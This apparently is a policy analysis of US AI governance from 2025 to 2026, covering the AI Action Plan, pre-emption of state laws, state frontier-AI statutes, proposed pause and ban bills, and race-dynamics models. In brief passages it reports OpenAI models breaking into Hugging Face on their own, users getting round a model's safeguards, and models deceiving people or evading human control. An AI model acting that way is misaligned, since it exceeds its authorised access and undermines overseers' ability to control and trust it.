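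The declaration is mainly about spreading the benefits of AI through cheaper access, training and scientific research. In the section on security, the endorsers recognised the importance of "industry-led voluntary measures" and a shared collection of tools and benchmarks. The word "voluntary" appears ten times in the short document, which probably helps explain why the Trump administration could accept it. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, said at the same summit, "We totally reject global governance of AI" (Perrigo, 2026, *World Leaders Near Declaration on AI, Indian Government Says*). Brookings read the endorsement as a hint that Washington might be open to non-binding cooperation.

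Companies were also promising less. The Seoul commitments had included holding back dangerous models. In New Delhi, companies volunteered to share data on how people use AI and to improve its performance in under-represented languages, which is useful but doesn't address when to stop. Meanwhile, some of the same executives were predicting enormous change. Sam Altman of OpenAI said early forms of superintelligence might be only a couple of years away, and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind thought that artificial general intelligence, roughly AI that matches people across most mental tasks, could arrive within five years.

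Safety was still discussed at the summit, though the declaration left it out. Bengio presented a second International AI Safety Report, which discussed danger thresholds and "if-then" commitments, meaning promises to take set precautions if a model reaches a given capability. According to Brookings, the renamed US institute was still convening the international network of safety institutes. A future agreement could draw on this technical work. DFRLab's *From Delhi to Geneva, what’s next for AI governance?* (2026) looked to the UN Dialogue to supply the accountability mechanisms missing from the declaration.

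Anton Leicht, a visiting scholar at the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, doubted that a global meeting had the leverage to do this. He told Perrigo that frontier AI comes almost entirely from the United States and, to a lesser extent, China, so nothing forces those two countries to listen to anyone else. China was almost absent from the New Delhi summit, which fell in the week of Chinese New Year, but it endorsed the text. The American and Chinese endorsements are weak evidence of whether the two countries would accept limits in direct talks.

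Switzerland will host the next summit in Geneva on 21 and 22 June 2027. The Swiss Federal Council's *Federal Council sets out strategic direction for the Geneva AI Summit 2027* (2026) gives the theme as "Bridging Innovation and Trust" and lists the "trustworthy, responsible and safe use of AI" as one of two priorities, alongside prosperity. Safety is therefore back on the official agenda, but this priority concerns how AI is used and may not lead to discussion of how fast companies develop it.

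## What did the July 2025 AI Action Plan remove, and what did it keep?

Trump's January 2025 order gave officials 180 days to write a national AI plan, and the White House published the plan, *Winning the Race*, on 23 July. It removed few rules on AI developers, because the January revocation had left hardly any. It kept government testing of frontier models for weapons-related dangers and added some safety research, but did not require developers to take part. Most of the document is about building data centres, promoting AI use and selling American AI abroad.

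### What the plan could do by itself

The White House's *America's AI Action Plan* (2025) has three "pillars": innovation, infrastructure, and international diplomacy and security. Michael Kratsios, the science adviser, signed it with David Sacks and Marco Rubio, who was then acting national security adviser. Wikipedia's *AI Action Plan* names Dean Ball, an adviser in the White House science office, as the main staff drafter and gives the number of proposed actions as more than 90. The Wilson Center, a Washington research institute, counted 103.

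The plan has no legal force of its own. It calls its contents "policy recommendations", nearly all of them for federal agencies. *Trump's Plan for AI*, from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, stressed that these were proposals, limited to the tools the federal government has. To carry one out, an agency still needs an existing legal power, money from Congress or an order from the president.

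Trump signed three such orders on the same day. One required agencies to buy only large language models that put accuracy, objectivity and ideological neutrality first. The budget office had 120 days to issue guidance, and agencies then had 90 days to adopt procedures, according to Akin Gump's *White House Issues Long-Awaited AI Action Plan and Accompanying Executive Orders*. Another order sped up permits for data centres and their power supply. The third created a programme to export packages of American AI technology, from chips to applications.

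The Wilson Center's *America's AI Action Plan After One Year* (2026) checked all 103 recommendations against the public record up to 27 August 2026. It judged 7 complete, 54 partly implemented and 9 in progress, and could not verify the other 33. The standard for "complete" was generous, since an agency could meet it by publishing a document or opening a programme. The audit found much less evidence of results.

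### Five actions against red tape

The plan's section on "red tape and onerous regulation" contains only five recommended actions. Under two of them, the White House science office would ask businesses and the public for examples of federal rules that hinder AI, and the budget office would work with every agency to revise or repeal such rules.

In September 2025, the White House science office's *Notice of Request for Information; Regulatory Reform on Artificial Intelligence* (OSTP, 2025) asked for examples of federal rules that hinder AI. Americans for Prosperity (2025), a free-market campaign group, replied that many regulations predate modern AI and can unintentionally delay useful tools. That is plausible in fields such as medicine and transport, where rules often assume a human is doing the work. The Wilson Center's account of the search for such rules mentions the request but no rule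 that an agency repealed because of it.

The plan also directed the Federal Trade Commission, which enforces consumer protection law, to review AI investigations begun under Biden and seek to change or cancel any past orders that "unduly burden AI innovation". In December 2025 the commission voted 2–0 to cancel a 2024 order against Rytr, a company whose AI writing assistant could produce fake customer reviews. The order had banned Rytr from offering any AI service for writing reviews. According to Mintz's *Emerging Federal AI Strategy* (2026), this was the first action under the review, and an unusual one, because the commission rarely reopens a case unless the company asks.

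The FTC kept policing AI companies. *A Look at the FTC's Current Approach to AI Regulation* (DiResta, 2026) describes continuing cases against firms that lied about their products, including an $18 million judgment in a proposed order against Air AI. In July 2026 the commission proposed a policy under which a developer could be deceiving customers if it secretly steered a model away from accurate answers.

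The Rytr decision matters to frontier AI mainly for the commission's reasoning that it could not condemn a tool merely because someone might misuse it. That is sensible for a writing assistant, but a halt at a capability threshold depends on the opposite principle, that some models are too dangerous to release because of what people could do with them. The decision interprets consumer law and would not stop Congress from requiring such a halt.

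Another item used federal money to discourage state rules. The budget office was to have agencies consider a state's "AI regulatory climate" when awarding discretionary AI funding, and limit that funding if the state's rules might make it less effective. Under the remaining item, the Federal Communications Commission was to evaluate whether state AI laws interfered with its own work. The plan also said the federal government should not interfere with "prudent laws" that did not unduly restrict innovation.

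Trump went further in December 2025. He ordered the Commerce Department to make states with "onerous" AI laws ineligible for part of a $42.45 billion broadband programme, "to the maximum extent allowed by Federal law", as Lawfare quotes the order. That part was the money states did not spend on building networks, which one analyst estimated at more than $22 billion.

By September 2026 the Commerce Department had repeatedly missed its own deadlines for explaining how states could use that money, according to Roll Call's *Senators press administration for answers on broadband funds* (2026). Even so, some Missouri legislators hesitated over an AI bill in April 2026 because they feared losing $900 million, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Missouri Lawmakers Fear AI Bill Could Jeopardize Non-Deployment Funds* (2026).

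The plan's section on free speech calls for NIST, the standards agency, to delete references to misinformation, diversity and climate change from its AI Risk Management Framework, a guide that companies use to find and manage problems with their systems. The Wilson Center's review does not discuss whether NIST has done so. Companies were never required to follow the framework, and the deletions would not affect tests for dangerous capabilities.

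### Faster permits for data centres

The deregulation most likely to speed up frontier AI concerned data centres and electricity. In July 2025 no federal rule stopped companies from training larger models, but they still needed data centres to house the chips and enough power to run them. The plan called for exempting more data-centre work from full environmental review, extending a fast-track permit process to these projects and opening federal land to them.

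Agencies acted on all of this, with few results so far. A data centre expansion in Richmond became the first such project on the fast track, and the Energy Department chose four federal sites. But the Wilson Center found no completed data centre, no added power and no measurable cut in permit times that it could attribute to the plan. It blamed this largely on how hard it has become to build infrastructure in America.

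### The safety work

The plan put CAISI, the former AI Safety Institute, in charge of evaluating frontier models for national security risks, in partnership with their developers. It lists cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction, explosives and new security vulnerabilities as risks. It leaves out models that evade human control through deception, which Biden's order had included.

The center later published evaluations of the Chinese models DeepSeek V4 Pro and GLM-5.2 and, with its British counterpart, a preliminary study of the cyber abilities of a third Chinese model, Kimi K3. American models got more attention after 2 June 2026, when Trump signed *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (White House, 2026), an order on AI and cybersecurity. The order called for classified tests of models' cyber abilities and had the director of the National Security Agency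 decide which models were capable enough to count as "covered". Developers could choose to give the government access to those models for up to 30 days before releasing them to other trusted partners.

Ropes & Gray's *Trump's AI Cybersecurity Order* (2026) called this the administration's first direct engagement with evaluating frontier models before release. According to BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), Trump rejected a broader draft on 21 May, hours before he was due to sign it, reportedly because Sacks had raised concerns. Curi's *Inside Trump's new AI playbook* (2026), citing unnamed sources, reported that the Commerce Department had used voluntary reviews for top models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google by October.

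One advantage over Biden's reporting rule is that the threshold depends on what a model can do, so a developer could not stay below it just by training efficiently. But the tests cover only cyber abilities, and a developer can decline to take part.

The testing center is also weak. The administration has renamed it again, as the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, or CAISSI. *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press report carried by ABC News in November, found that the center had no permanent head and had stopped publishing its research. It gets $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's funding. The White House had asked the center's officials to report informally to a White House office. Critics feared this would let politics affect the findings, though others hoped it would bring the center more money and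 influence.

Research on how models work got a more prominent place than a reader of the plan's title might expect. The plan says plainly that the inner workings of frontier AI are "poorly understood", and that unpredictable systems are hard to use where lives are at stake. It asked DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, to start a programme on three problems:

- interpretability, or working out why a model produces a particular output
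- control, or keeping an AI system within set limits
- robustness against inputs that someone has designed to make a model fail

The research is in the plan because of its military usefulness, but anyone worried about a rogue system would want it too. The Wilson Center does not discuss whether the DARPA programme has begun.

The plan came closest to ordinary regulation in biosecurity. It would require any institution with federal research money to buy synthetic DNA from suppliers that screen both the order and the customer, to make it harder for anyone to assemble a dangerous virus. *2025 AI Action Plan* (2025), archived by AGORA, calls for enforcement "rather than relying on voluntary attestation". The plan also directed the science office to help suppliers share information about suspicious customers. More than a year later, the Wilson Center found neither the new enforcement nor the information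 sharing in place. The 2024 framework still applied, under which suppliers only have to state that they follow the screening rules.

The plan called for stronger enforcement of export controls and new limits on components of chipmaking machines. It also called for Washington to put pressure, including through tariffs, on allies that sold China what America would not. The Wilson Center saw no major revision of the controls on chipmaking equipment by August 2026. The plan also suggested using features on advanced chips to check which country they are in. If that worked, inspectors could use the same technology to check an agreement to slow down, because they would need to know where the large clusters were.

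### Would any of it slow development?

None of these measures limits how fast an American company may improve its models.

| Safety measure | Who has to act | Effect on the pace of US frontier AI |
|---|---|---|
| Testing before release | Government testers, and developers that volunteer | At most a short delay to a release, none to training |
| Interpretability and control research | Federal research agencies | None directly |
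| DNA screening | Researchers with federal money and their suppliers | None |
| Export controls | Companies that sell chips and chipmaking equipment | None at home; the aim is to slow rivals |

Some of the safety research could speed up the adoption of AI. If researchers learn to make models predictable, the armed forces will be able to use them sooner, which is the reason the plan gives for funding the research. The research therefore cannot substitute for a limit on the pace of AI development, though that is not a reason to oppose it.

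The government did restrict a frontier model in June 2026, though not under one of the plan's recommendations. According to the Wilson Center, it placed a temporary export control on Anthropic's newest system, limiting access for non-Americans, after the company's partners reported ways around its safeguards. The control did not stop Anthropic from training its next model.

### The case for speed

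America's AI Action Plan argues that whoever has the largest AI ecosystem will set the world's standards and gain most of the economic and military benefits. It also argues that if America does not sell its technology to its allies, they will come to depend on its rivals. In the White House announcement (2025), Rubio called winning the AI race "non-negotiable." The plan expects AI to produce new drugs, materials and sources of energy, so delay would also hold back benefits at home.

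The plan also contains a safety argument. Because America leads, the dangers in its models are "likely to be a preview" of what its adversaries will soon have. A government that sees a dangerous capability at home first has some time to prepare defences. But Sacks put the lead at only six to nine months in June 2026, as reported in Moriarty (2026), *Ex-White House ‘AI czar’ warns US could lose AI race to China*. If he is right, a year's pause by America alone would use up both the lead and the early warning.

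Scott Kupor, co-chair of the task force Trump set up in 2026 to coordinate AI policy, also raised a practical objection to fixed rules. He told Curi that the worst mistake would be to assume "a static set of knowledge" and regulate on that basis. The history of Biden's compute threshold partly supports his view.

I find this case fairly strong against slowing down alone.

The plan does not discuss a coordinated slowdown. Its section on international bodies is about countering Chinese influence and promoting governance that favours innovation. The early-warning argument also depends on someone acting on the warning. A six-month lead does not improve safety if developers use all of it to build the next model.

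### The case against

Critics can accept that America should lead in AI and still object that the plan left safety to companies' goodwill. Caroline Siegel Singh of the Federation of American Scientists told the Associated Press that she wanted nonpartisan or bipartisan experts to set policy on such powerful technology. The administration answers that companies will police themselves under voluntary commitments it secured in September 2026. Kupor and other officials think outside audits and reports to company boards will work because securities law gives them legal force.

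After the government began vetting and restricting models in 2026, AI executives who had backed Trump's deregulation called his improvised measures worse than anything Biden had proposed, according to Politico reporting summarised in *Silicon Valley paid to kill AI regulation* (Constantin, 2026). They had an obvious interest in saying so, but their complaint is fair. The government still had reasons to intervene after removing the rules, and when a dangerous model appeared, officials had no settled procedure for dealing with it.

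"Deregulatory" therefore only partly describes the plan. It fits the five actions on red tape and the changes to permits. But the sections on interpretability, national security testing and biosecurity contain ten actions, and the plan would add requirements for DNA buyers, chip exporters and companies that sell AI to the government. Overall, the plan is closer to an industrial policy, with the government using land, money and diplomacy to make American AI grow faster. For anyone hoping for a slowdown, this is worse news than deregulation alone, because the government was promoting faster growth as well as removing rules.

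## Did Congress and the states deregulate too?

Congress and the states did not follow the White House in deregulating AI. In 2025 Congress twice rejected attempts to stop states from regulating AI, and by July 2026 California, New York and Illinois each had a law aimed at frontier developers. But Congress had passed no safety law by December 2026, and the state laws require companies to disclose what they are doing without limiting the pace of their work.

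### The ten-year ban and the 99–1 vote

Opponents of state AI rules relied on pre-emption, in which federal law displaces state law. Newser's *Big Bill's AI Regulatory Ban Was Shot Down 99-1* recounts that Senator Ted Cruz, the Texas Republican who chairs the Commerce Committee, suggested a pause on state AI rules at a hearing in May 2025. House Republicans put a ten-year ban on such rules into that summer's budget bill, which the House passed.

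Cruz's committee then tied the ban to $500 million in new broadband funding, according to Reason's *Senate Votes 99–1 To Remove AI Moratorium from 'Big, Beautiful Bill'*. The Senate can pass a budget bill with a simple majority, but only if its provisions affect federal spending or revenue. A ban on state AI laws with no money attached would have had trouble meeting that test.

Bloomberg Government's *Senate Votes 99-1 to Strip AI Provision From Trump’s Tax Bill* (2025) reports that Microsoft and Meta treated the ban as a top priority and that Trump's advisers David Sacks and Michael Kratsios supported it. Opposition extended well beyond the Democratic Party. Inside Privacy's *Senate nixes state AI enforcement moratorium for now* lists 40 state attorneys general, 17 Republican governors and legislators from all 50 states as opponents.

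A few Republican senators also argued that the ban would let deepfake videos spread, endanger jobs and infringe on states' rights, according to The Markup's *State AI regulations safe after Senate strips moratorium from big beautiful bill* (2025). Some thought their states already had valuable AI rules and disliked the threat to broadband grants, Axios' *Senate strips AI moratorium* (2025) reported.

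Marsha Blackburn of Tennessee, who was worried about state laws on children's safety and privacy, negotiated a compromise with Cruz that would have cut the ban to five years and exempted certain state laws. Maria Cantwell, the committee's senior Democrat, called the new version "just another giveaway to tech companies", as quoted in IAPP's *US Senate abandons proposed state AI law as compromise falls through*. Blackburn then dropped the deal and joined Cantwell in an amendment to remove the ban.

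Early on 1 July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1, with Cruz in the majority, to adopt the amendment removing the ban. Thom Tillis, a North Carolina Republican, cast the only vote against it.

The margin exaggerates how much senators disliked pre-emption, because once the compromise had collapsed, they had little to gain by voting for a lost provision. Hardly any of the argument was about frontier AI. Cantwell's examples in the Senate Commerce Committee's *Senate Strikes AI Moratorium from Budget Reconciliation Bill in Overwhelming 99-1 Vote* were robocalls, deepfakes and self-driving vehicles. The vote is good evidence that Congress would not override state consumer protections without replacing them, but much weaker evidence that senators wanted to restrain the leading AI companies.

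### An executive order against state laws

Republicans tried again that December to block state AI laws, this time through the annual defence bill, which Congress has to pass. They dropped the idea after it met resistance. John Thune, the Senate majority leader, called it "controversial" and said both sides were "kind of dug in", according to *Republicans drop Trump-ordered block on state AI laws from defense bill*.

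Trump then signed an executive order on 11 December 2025. The White House's *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) argues that 50 different sets of rules make compliance harder, particularly for start-ups, and that America must win a race for supremacy in AI. A president cannot repeal a state law by order, and ZwillGen's *Trump Executive Order Targets State AI Laws* (2025) advised companies that state laws stayed enforceable unless a court or Congress acted. The order therefore told federal agencies to find indirect ways of getting rid of them:

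- The Attorney General had 30 days to set up a task force whose only job was to challenge state AI laws in court.
- The Commerce Department had 90 days to publish a list of "onerous" state laws, which it would also use to withhold broadband money.
- The Federal Communications Commission was to consider a federal disclosure standard for AI models that would override conflicting state laws.

The last item most directly threatened state rules on frontier AI, because those rules mostly require disclosure. Commerce's list also had to include laws that might force developers to reveal information in violation of the First Amendment.

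Commerce's list was due on 11 March 2026, and Axios' *Trump's missed AI deadlines* (2026) reported in late April that agencies were behind on the work the order required. The White House did send Congress a four-page outline for a pre-emption law in March. It proposed that states keep their general laws on fraud, consumer protection and children's safety but lose the power to regulate AI development, which it called "an inherently interstate phenomenon", as quoted in Biometric Update's *Senate Republicans press national AI framework to preempt states*. The proposal would keep most of the state rules senators had defended in 2025 and remove the ones aimed at frontier developers.

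The administration joined lawsuits that Elon Musk's company xAI had already started. xAI sued on 9 April 2026 to block a Colorado law against "algorithmic discrimination", which applied to AI used in decisions such as mortgage lending, student admissions and hiring. The Justice Department (2026) moved to join the case later that month, arguing that the law violated the constitutional guarantee of equal protection. Colorado's attorney general agreed not to enforce the law against xAI until the court had ruled on a request to suspend the law, according to Jenner & Block's *DOJ Joins xAI in Lawsuit Challenging Colorado AI Act*.

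Colorado backed down before any such ruling. A replacement bill dropped the mandatory bias audits and moved the starting date to January 2027 (AI Law Wiki, *News DOJ Complaint xAI Colorado May 2026*, 2026). The original law was gone by July (Sequeira, *Trump administration targets state AI laws over ideology*, 2026). In August the Justice Department also backed xAI against Minnesota's ban on AI tools that make fake nude images. A federal judge was then considering whether to suspend the ban (Constantin, *DOJ backs xAI in fight over Minnesota nudify ban*, 2026).

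So federal lawsuits can make a state retreat, but neither case concerned frontier safety. The equal-protection argument against Colorado would be hard to use against a law that requires a company to publish its safety plan. A challenge to the frontier laws would more likely rest on free speech or interstate commerce, both of which Trump's order mentions.

### What the three state laws require

States kept legislating. In 2025, 38 of them adopted about 100 AI measures, according to ASIS International's *Trump Signs AI EO*. Most have little to do with the most capable models. The exceptions are California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315. EDUCAUSE's *Trump Signs AI Executive Order as States Implement AI Laws* gives the starting dates of the first two, and The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026) describes most of their duties.

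| | California, SB 53 | New York, RAISE Act |
|---|---|---|
| Who is covered | Developers of models trained with more than 10^26 operations; the heaviest duties are for those with over $500 million in annual revenue | Large frontier developers with over $500 million in annual revenue |
| What they must publish | A safety framework | A safety framework |
| Deadline for reporting a critical safety incident | 15 days | 72 hours |
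| Independent audits | Not required | Not required |
| Maximum fine | $1 million per violation | $1 million for a first violation |
| In force from | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 |

SB 53 also protects whistleblowers at AI companies. Illinois's SB 315, signed in July 2026, is similar to the other two laws and takes effect at the start of 2027. It mainly adds a requirement for annual independent audits of large frontier developers, beginning in 2028. Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026) calls this the first such requirement in any state.

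None of these laws limits the speed of AI development. A developer can comply by publishing and following a framework that allows it to train ever larger models as quickly as it likes. The laws do not set a level of danger at which a company has to stop, and incident reports arrive only after something has gone wrong. The fines are also small, since $1 million is 0.2% of annual revenue for a developer just above the revenue threshold.

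The state laws still improve on the voluntary Seoul promises, because publishing a safety framework is now a legal duty in the state where most of the leading developers are based. Illinois's audits may be the most useful part, because an auditor can check whether a company follows its framework, although the company still writes it.

California's compute threshold has the same weakness as Biden's, since most of the 2026 Claude models would fall below it, according to Jared Kaplan. A company with any model above the threshold must still publish a framework, but the duties that apply to each new frontier model would not cover some of the most capable models.

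States can also use their ordinary consumer laws. On 14 October 2026 the attorneys general of eight states sued OpenAI, alleging that it had marketed ChatGPT as safe while speeding up its safety testing. Zweifel-Keegan, in *The state enforcement playbook is already spreading beyond social media*, wrote that attorneys general were newly willing to act quickly against AI developers. If the states win, rushing safety tests will expose developers to liability that none of the three frontier laws clearly imposes. The allegations are still unproven, however, and the suits are mainly about children's safety.

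### Pre-emption with something in return

By 2026 the sponsors of pre-emption were offering federal rules in exchange. In June, Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released a draft of the Great American AI Act. According to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026), it would block state laws on AI development for three years and create federal requirements for frontier developers. It would also give the government's AI testing center a statutory basis. The wording could displace all three state frontier laws, according to DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026).

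LawAI, a legal research institute, called the draft the best attempt so far at a federal framework for frontier AI, but said Congress should not pass it as written. It wanted narrower pre-emption and somewhat stronger federal powers. Those changes seem right to anyone who values the state laws mainly as a minimum standard, because three years is a long time to go without them if the federal duties are weaker.

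By September, Senate negotiators were considering a tougher bill. Their draft would have given AI companies a duty of care, a legal obligation to take reasonable steps to prevent harm. It would also have let the federal government block unsafe models and overridden state AI laws, according to *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026). *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill* (Solender, 2026) reported that Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, were meanwhile pressing for a vote on their own AI bill.

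The talks stalled within weeks. Cruz and Amy Klobuchar, the Minnesota Democrat working with him, said there would be no committee action before the November election. "I'm frustrated by that," Cruz told Everett and Gold in *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate* (2026). Senators had found it easier to agree on narrower harms. Steptoe's *Federal AI Legislative Tracker* (2026) lists a bill they passed in January that would let victims of sexual deepfakes sue.

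By early December, Congress had neither pre-empted the state laws nor enacted a federal safety standard for frontier developers, so those laws remained in place.

### Bills that would stop or slow development

A few federal bills go beyond disclosure. In July 2026, members of both parties introduced one that would let the Department of Homeland Security order the shutdown of AI systems capable of "catastrophic harm". Its sponsors cited an incident in which OpenAI models broke into the AI company Hugging Face on their own, according to Law360's *Proposed AI Bill Lets DHS Hit 'Kill Switch' On Risky Systems*. This power could contain a dangerous system but would not slow the development of such systems.

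Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar unveiled the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act on 23 September 2026. It would ban superintelligence permanently and pause advanced AI development until a new federal department had written safety rules. After the pause, companies would have to submit plans before developing an advanced system and get approval before releasing it, according to Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026). Individuals who broke the law could face up to 20 years in prison, and companies could face the "corporate death penalty".

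The bill's weak point is its definition of superintelligence. Sanders and Casar's *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act* covers any system that can "match or exceed" human cognitive performance across a broad range of tasks, so matching humans is enough. The bill would also ban systems with "precursor" traits, such as the ability to deceive people, help design weapons or modify their own functions. In November, Reason published a critique titled *Bernie Sanders' 'Superintelligence' Ban Would Criminalize Today's AI* (2026). The objection has some force, since current models can already deceive people. A regulator would have to decide how much of each trait is too much, and the sponsors' summary gives little guidance.

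The pause would bind companies in the United States but not their foreign rivals. The bill would make it American policy to seek international agreements against superintelligence, but companies would have to stop before any agreement existed. Casar acknowledged that some people, including some in the industry, opposed a mandatory pause on those terms. Even the Alliance for Secure AI, which wants an enforceable deal between Trump and Xi, declined to endorse the ban and asked for "a more measured approach".

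Cappelletti (2026), in *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence*, wrote that the bill was unlikely to pass a Republican Congress, where even milder rules had failed. A narrower ban on recursive self-improvement (AI that builds better AI) may do better. In November, Casar named it as a priority for the next Congress. John Hickenlooper, a Colorado Democrat well to the right of Sanders, sent his party's Senate leaders a letter asking them to consider the same ban (Office of Senator Hickenlooper, 2026). If AI research by AI is what makes progress accelerate, such a ban would in effect limit how fast AI advances. It would also be difficult to write, because AI already does much of the coding at the leading companies.

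### Voters, money and the next Congress

The November 2026 midterms gave Democrats majorities in both chambers of Congress from January. According to *The Next Senate Leader Must Avoid Closed-Door Hearings on AI* (Hickok and Rotenberg, 2026), more than half of voters told exit pollsters that AI and data centres were a "crucial or major factor" in their vote for Congress. But the question combined two subjects, so someone angry about a data centre's effect on electricity bills would have given the same answer as someone afraid of superintelligence. AI was rarely the headline issue in the campaign, according to *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy* (Lawfare, 2026).

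A poll by the Associated Press, the research centre NORC and the University of Chicago's energy institute, reported in September, found that 53% of Americans were extremely or very concerned about AI's environmental impact, up from 41% a year earlier. Like the previous poll, it suggests that a politician can win votes by promising to restrain the industry. But neither poll measured whether people would accept slower AI development, so they are weak evidence of support for a slowdown.

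Lobbying money has not settled the dispute over state AI laws either. In late 2025 *Forbes* described a $150 million lobbying fight over these laws, but not all of that was industry spending, because donors concerned about AI safety funded one side. The companies that wanted pre-emption lost twice that year despite White House support. Lobbying may have been more effective at keeping Congress from passing new rules, but Congress already had trouble agreeing on AI, so it is hard to say how much difference the money made.

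Chris Van Hollen, who is challenging Chuck Schumer to lead the new Democratic majority in the Senate, wants compulsory independent evaluation of leading AI companies and legal liability for the risks they create (Giella, 2026, *Chris Van Hollen unveils AI plan in Chuck Schumer Senate Majority Leader*). But Hickenlooper expected Democrats to hold at most 56 Senate seats, and most bills need 60 votes to get past a filibuster. Overriding a presidential veto takes two-thirds of the House and, if every senator votes, 67 senators. Trump has resisted calls for more oversight, including from the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI, so a strong federal law before 2029 would probably need either his signature or enough Republican votes to override his veto.

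The federal policy is fairly secure for two more years but fragile after that, because it depends on executive orders and on Congress failing to act. A president elected in 2028 could revoke the orders in a day, as Trump did with Biden's.

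## How does talk of winning a race create pressure to speed up?

The AI Action Plan and the December 2025 order against state laws both describe AI as a race that America must win. Race rhetoric is public language that presents AI development as a contest one country or company must win. It can make governments and companies move faster, even though it imposes no obligations, because each expects the others to hurry. That expectation adds to competitive pressure, which is the disadvantage an actor faces for being slower or more cautious than its rivals.

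### Why expectations can be enough

In a simple game, two rivals each choose to slow down or race. The table gives one rival's payoff in two versions of the game, which differ only in the reward for racing while the other slows.

| What you do | Your rival slows | Your rival races |
|---|---|---|
| Slow (both versions) | 4 | 1 |
| Race, in an assurance game | 3 | 2 |
| Race, in a prisoner's dilemma | 5 | 2 |

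In the assurance game you do best by copying your rival, so your choice depends on what you expect your rival to do. If p is the chance that your rival slows, your average payoff from slowing is 4p + 1(1 − p), or 1 + 3p. Your average payoff from racing is 3p + 2(1 − p), or 2 + p. Slowing is better only if p is above 50%. At 60%, slowing yields 2.8 and racing 2.6, while at 40%, slowing yields 2.2 and racing 2.4.

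If you thought a rival was 60% likely to hold back and its speeches lower your estimate to 40%, racing becomes your better choice, even though the technology and the stakes haven't changed. Once your rival sees you racing, it should race too. You each end up with a payoff of 2 when you could have had 4, though neither of you made a mistake given what you believed.

The 50% threshold depends on these invented payoffs, and other plausible numbers raise it. With Katja Grace's payoffs for even odds of ruin, a player should hold back only if it is more than 80% sure that its rival will. Domestic politics can also raise the threshold. If voters punish a leader for slowing while a rival races, so that the payoff for slowing alone falls from 1 to 0, the leader needs to be more than 67% sure that the rival will slow too.

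In the prisoner's dilemma, racing alone has a payoff of 5, perhaps because the winner expects lasting military or commercial dominance. If the rival slows with probability p, racing has an expected payoff of 2 + 3p, which is 1 more than slowing for every value of p. Reassurance fails because even if the rival is certain to slow, you get 5 by racing and 4 by slowing. A penalty of more than 1 on racing would make slowing the best choice whatever the rival did.

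Talk of winning a race can make each side think the other is less likely to slow down. It can also persuade leaders that the winner takes everything. That belief turns an assurance game, in which each side would slow down if it expected the other to, into a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by racing whatever the other does.

You have no reason in either game to tell your rival that you plan to race, because you are always better off if the rival slows, and announcing a race makes that less likely. A government might hope to discourage its rival into giving up, but the more obvious audience for such talk is voters, investors and legislators at home.

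### How careful will a racing team be?

Real developers also choose how many precautions to take. Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, modelled that choice for several teams trying to build the first very powerful AI. The model has four variables:

- the number of teams, n
- each team's capability, a random number between 0 and a maximum, µ
- each team's level of safety, s, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety)
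- the enmity between teams, e, from 0 (a team doesn't care who wins) to 1 (a rival's success is as bad as a disaster)

The team with the highest score wins, where a team's score is its capability minus its safety level s. The winner's AI works with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster. Success is worth 1 to the winner and 1 − e to every other team, while a disaster is worth 0 to everyone. The maximum capability, µ, sets how much capability matters compared with neglecting safety. At µ = 1, dropping every precaution makes up for the whole gap between the least and most capable team possible.

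Armstrong and colleagues looked for the Nash equilibrium, the point where no team would gain by changing its safety level on its own. Suppose no team knows how capable any team is, including itself. If one team cuts its safety by a small amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/µ, and winning instead of losing to a rival is worth s × e. But it also becomes ε more likely to cause a disaster in the one in n races it would have won anyway. The equilibrium is where the gain and loss balance, at s = µ/(en), or at complete safety if that formula gives more than 1.

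Extra teams increase the danger because a team with many rivals will probably lose the race whatever it does. It therefore risks less by being careless, while the gain from carelessness stays the same.

The table applies their formulas with µ = 1 to find the chance of a disaster.

| Teams and enmity | Nobody knows any team's capability | Each team knows only its own | Everyone knows everyone's |
|---|---|---|---|
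| 2 teams, enmity 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 5 teams, enmity 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |
| 2 teams, enmity 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 5 teams, enmity 0.5 | 60% | 72% | 67% |

Less hostility always reduces the risk, sometimes by a lot. Race rhetoric matters most here because a leader who calls a rival's success a catastrophe is arguing for an enmity close to 1. The paper suggests that rivals build trust, share discoveries or merge their projects.

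Armstrong and colleagues found that the race becomes more dangerous when teams know each other's capabilities. The most capable team then always wins, but its lead limits how much safety it can maintain without falling behind. With full enmity, a team that leads by 0.2 sets its safety at 0.2 and has an 80% chance of causing a disaster. When teams know only their own capability, the weak ones cut safety for a chance of winning.

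Some of these results have exceptions. Which kind of knowledge is worse depends on the other variables. If µ is 4, for example, two fully hostile teams have an 8% chance of disaster when each knows only its own capability and 23% when both know everything. Extra teams can also lower the risk when skill matters much more than recklessness and each team knows only its own capability. At µ = 10 and full enmity, the chance of disaster is 1.3% with two teams but 0.5% with five, because a weak, reckless team is unlikely to beat four others.

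Any agreement to slow down would need inspections, and the finding about knowledge does not necessarily count against them, because the teams in this model have made no promises and so there is no compliance to check. In Li Gan's model of a pause, monitoring stops either country from cheating. A sensible inspector would try to confirm that a rival was keeping to the limit while revealing as little as possible about how good its technology was. The paper itself warns that secrecy can get in the way of trust.

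These percentages are not forecasts. They come from a model of one race with one winner, in which teams judge the danger correctly and cannot drop out, make a deal or sabotage the leader.

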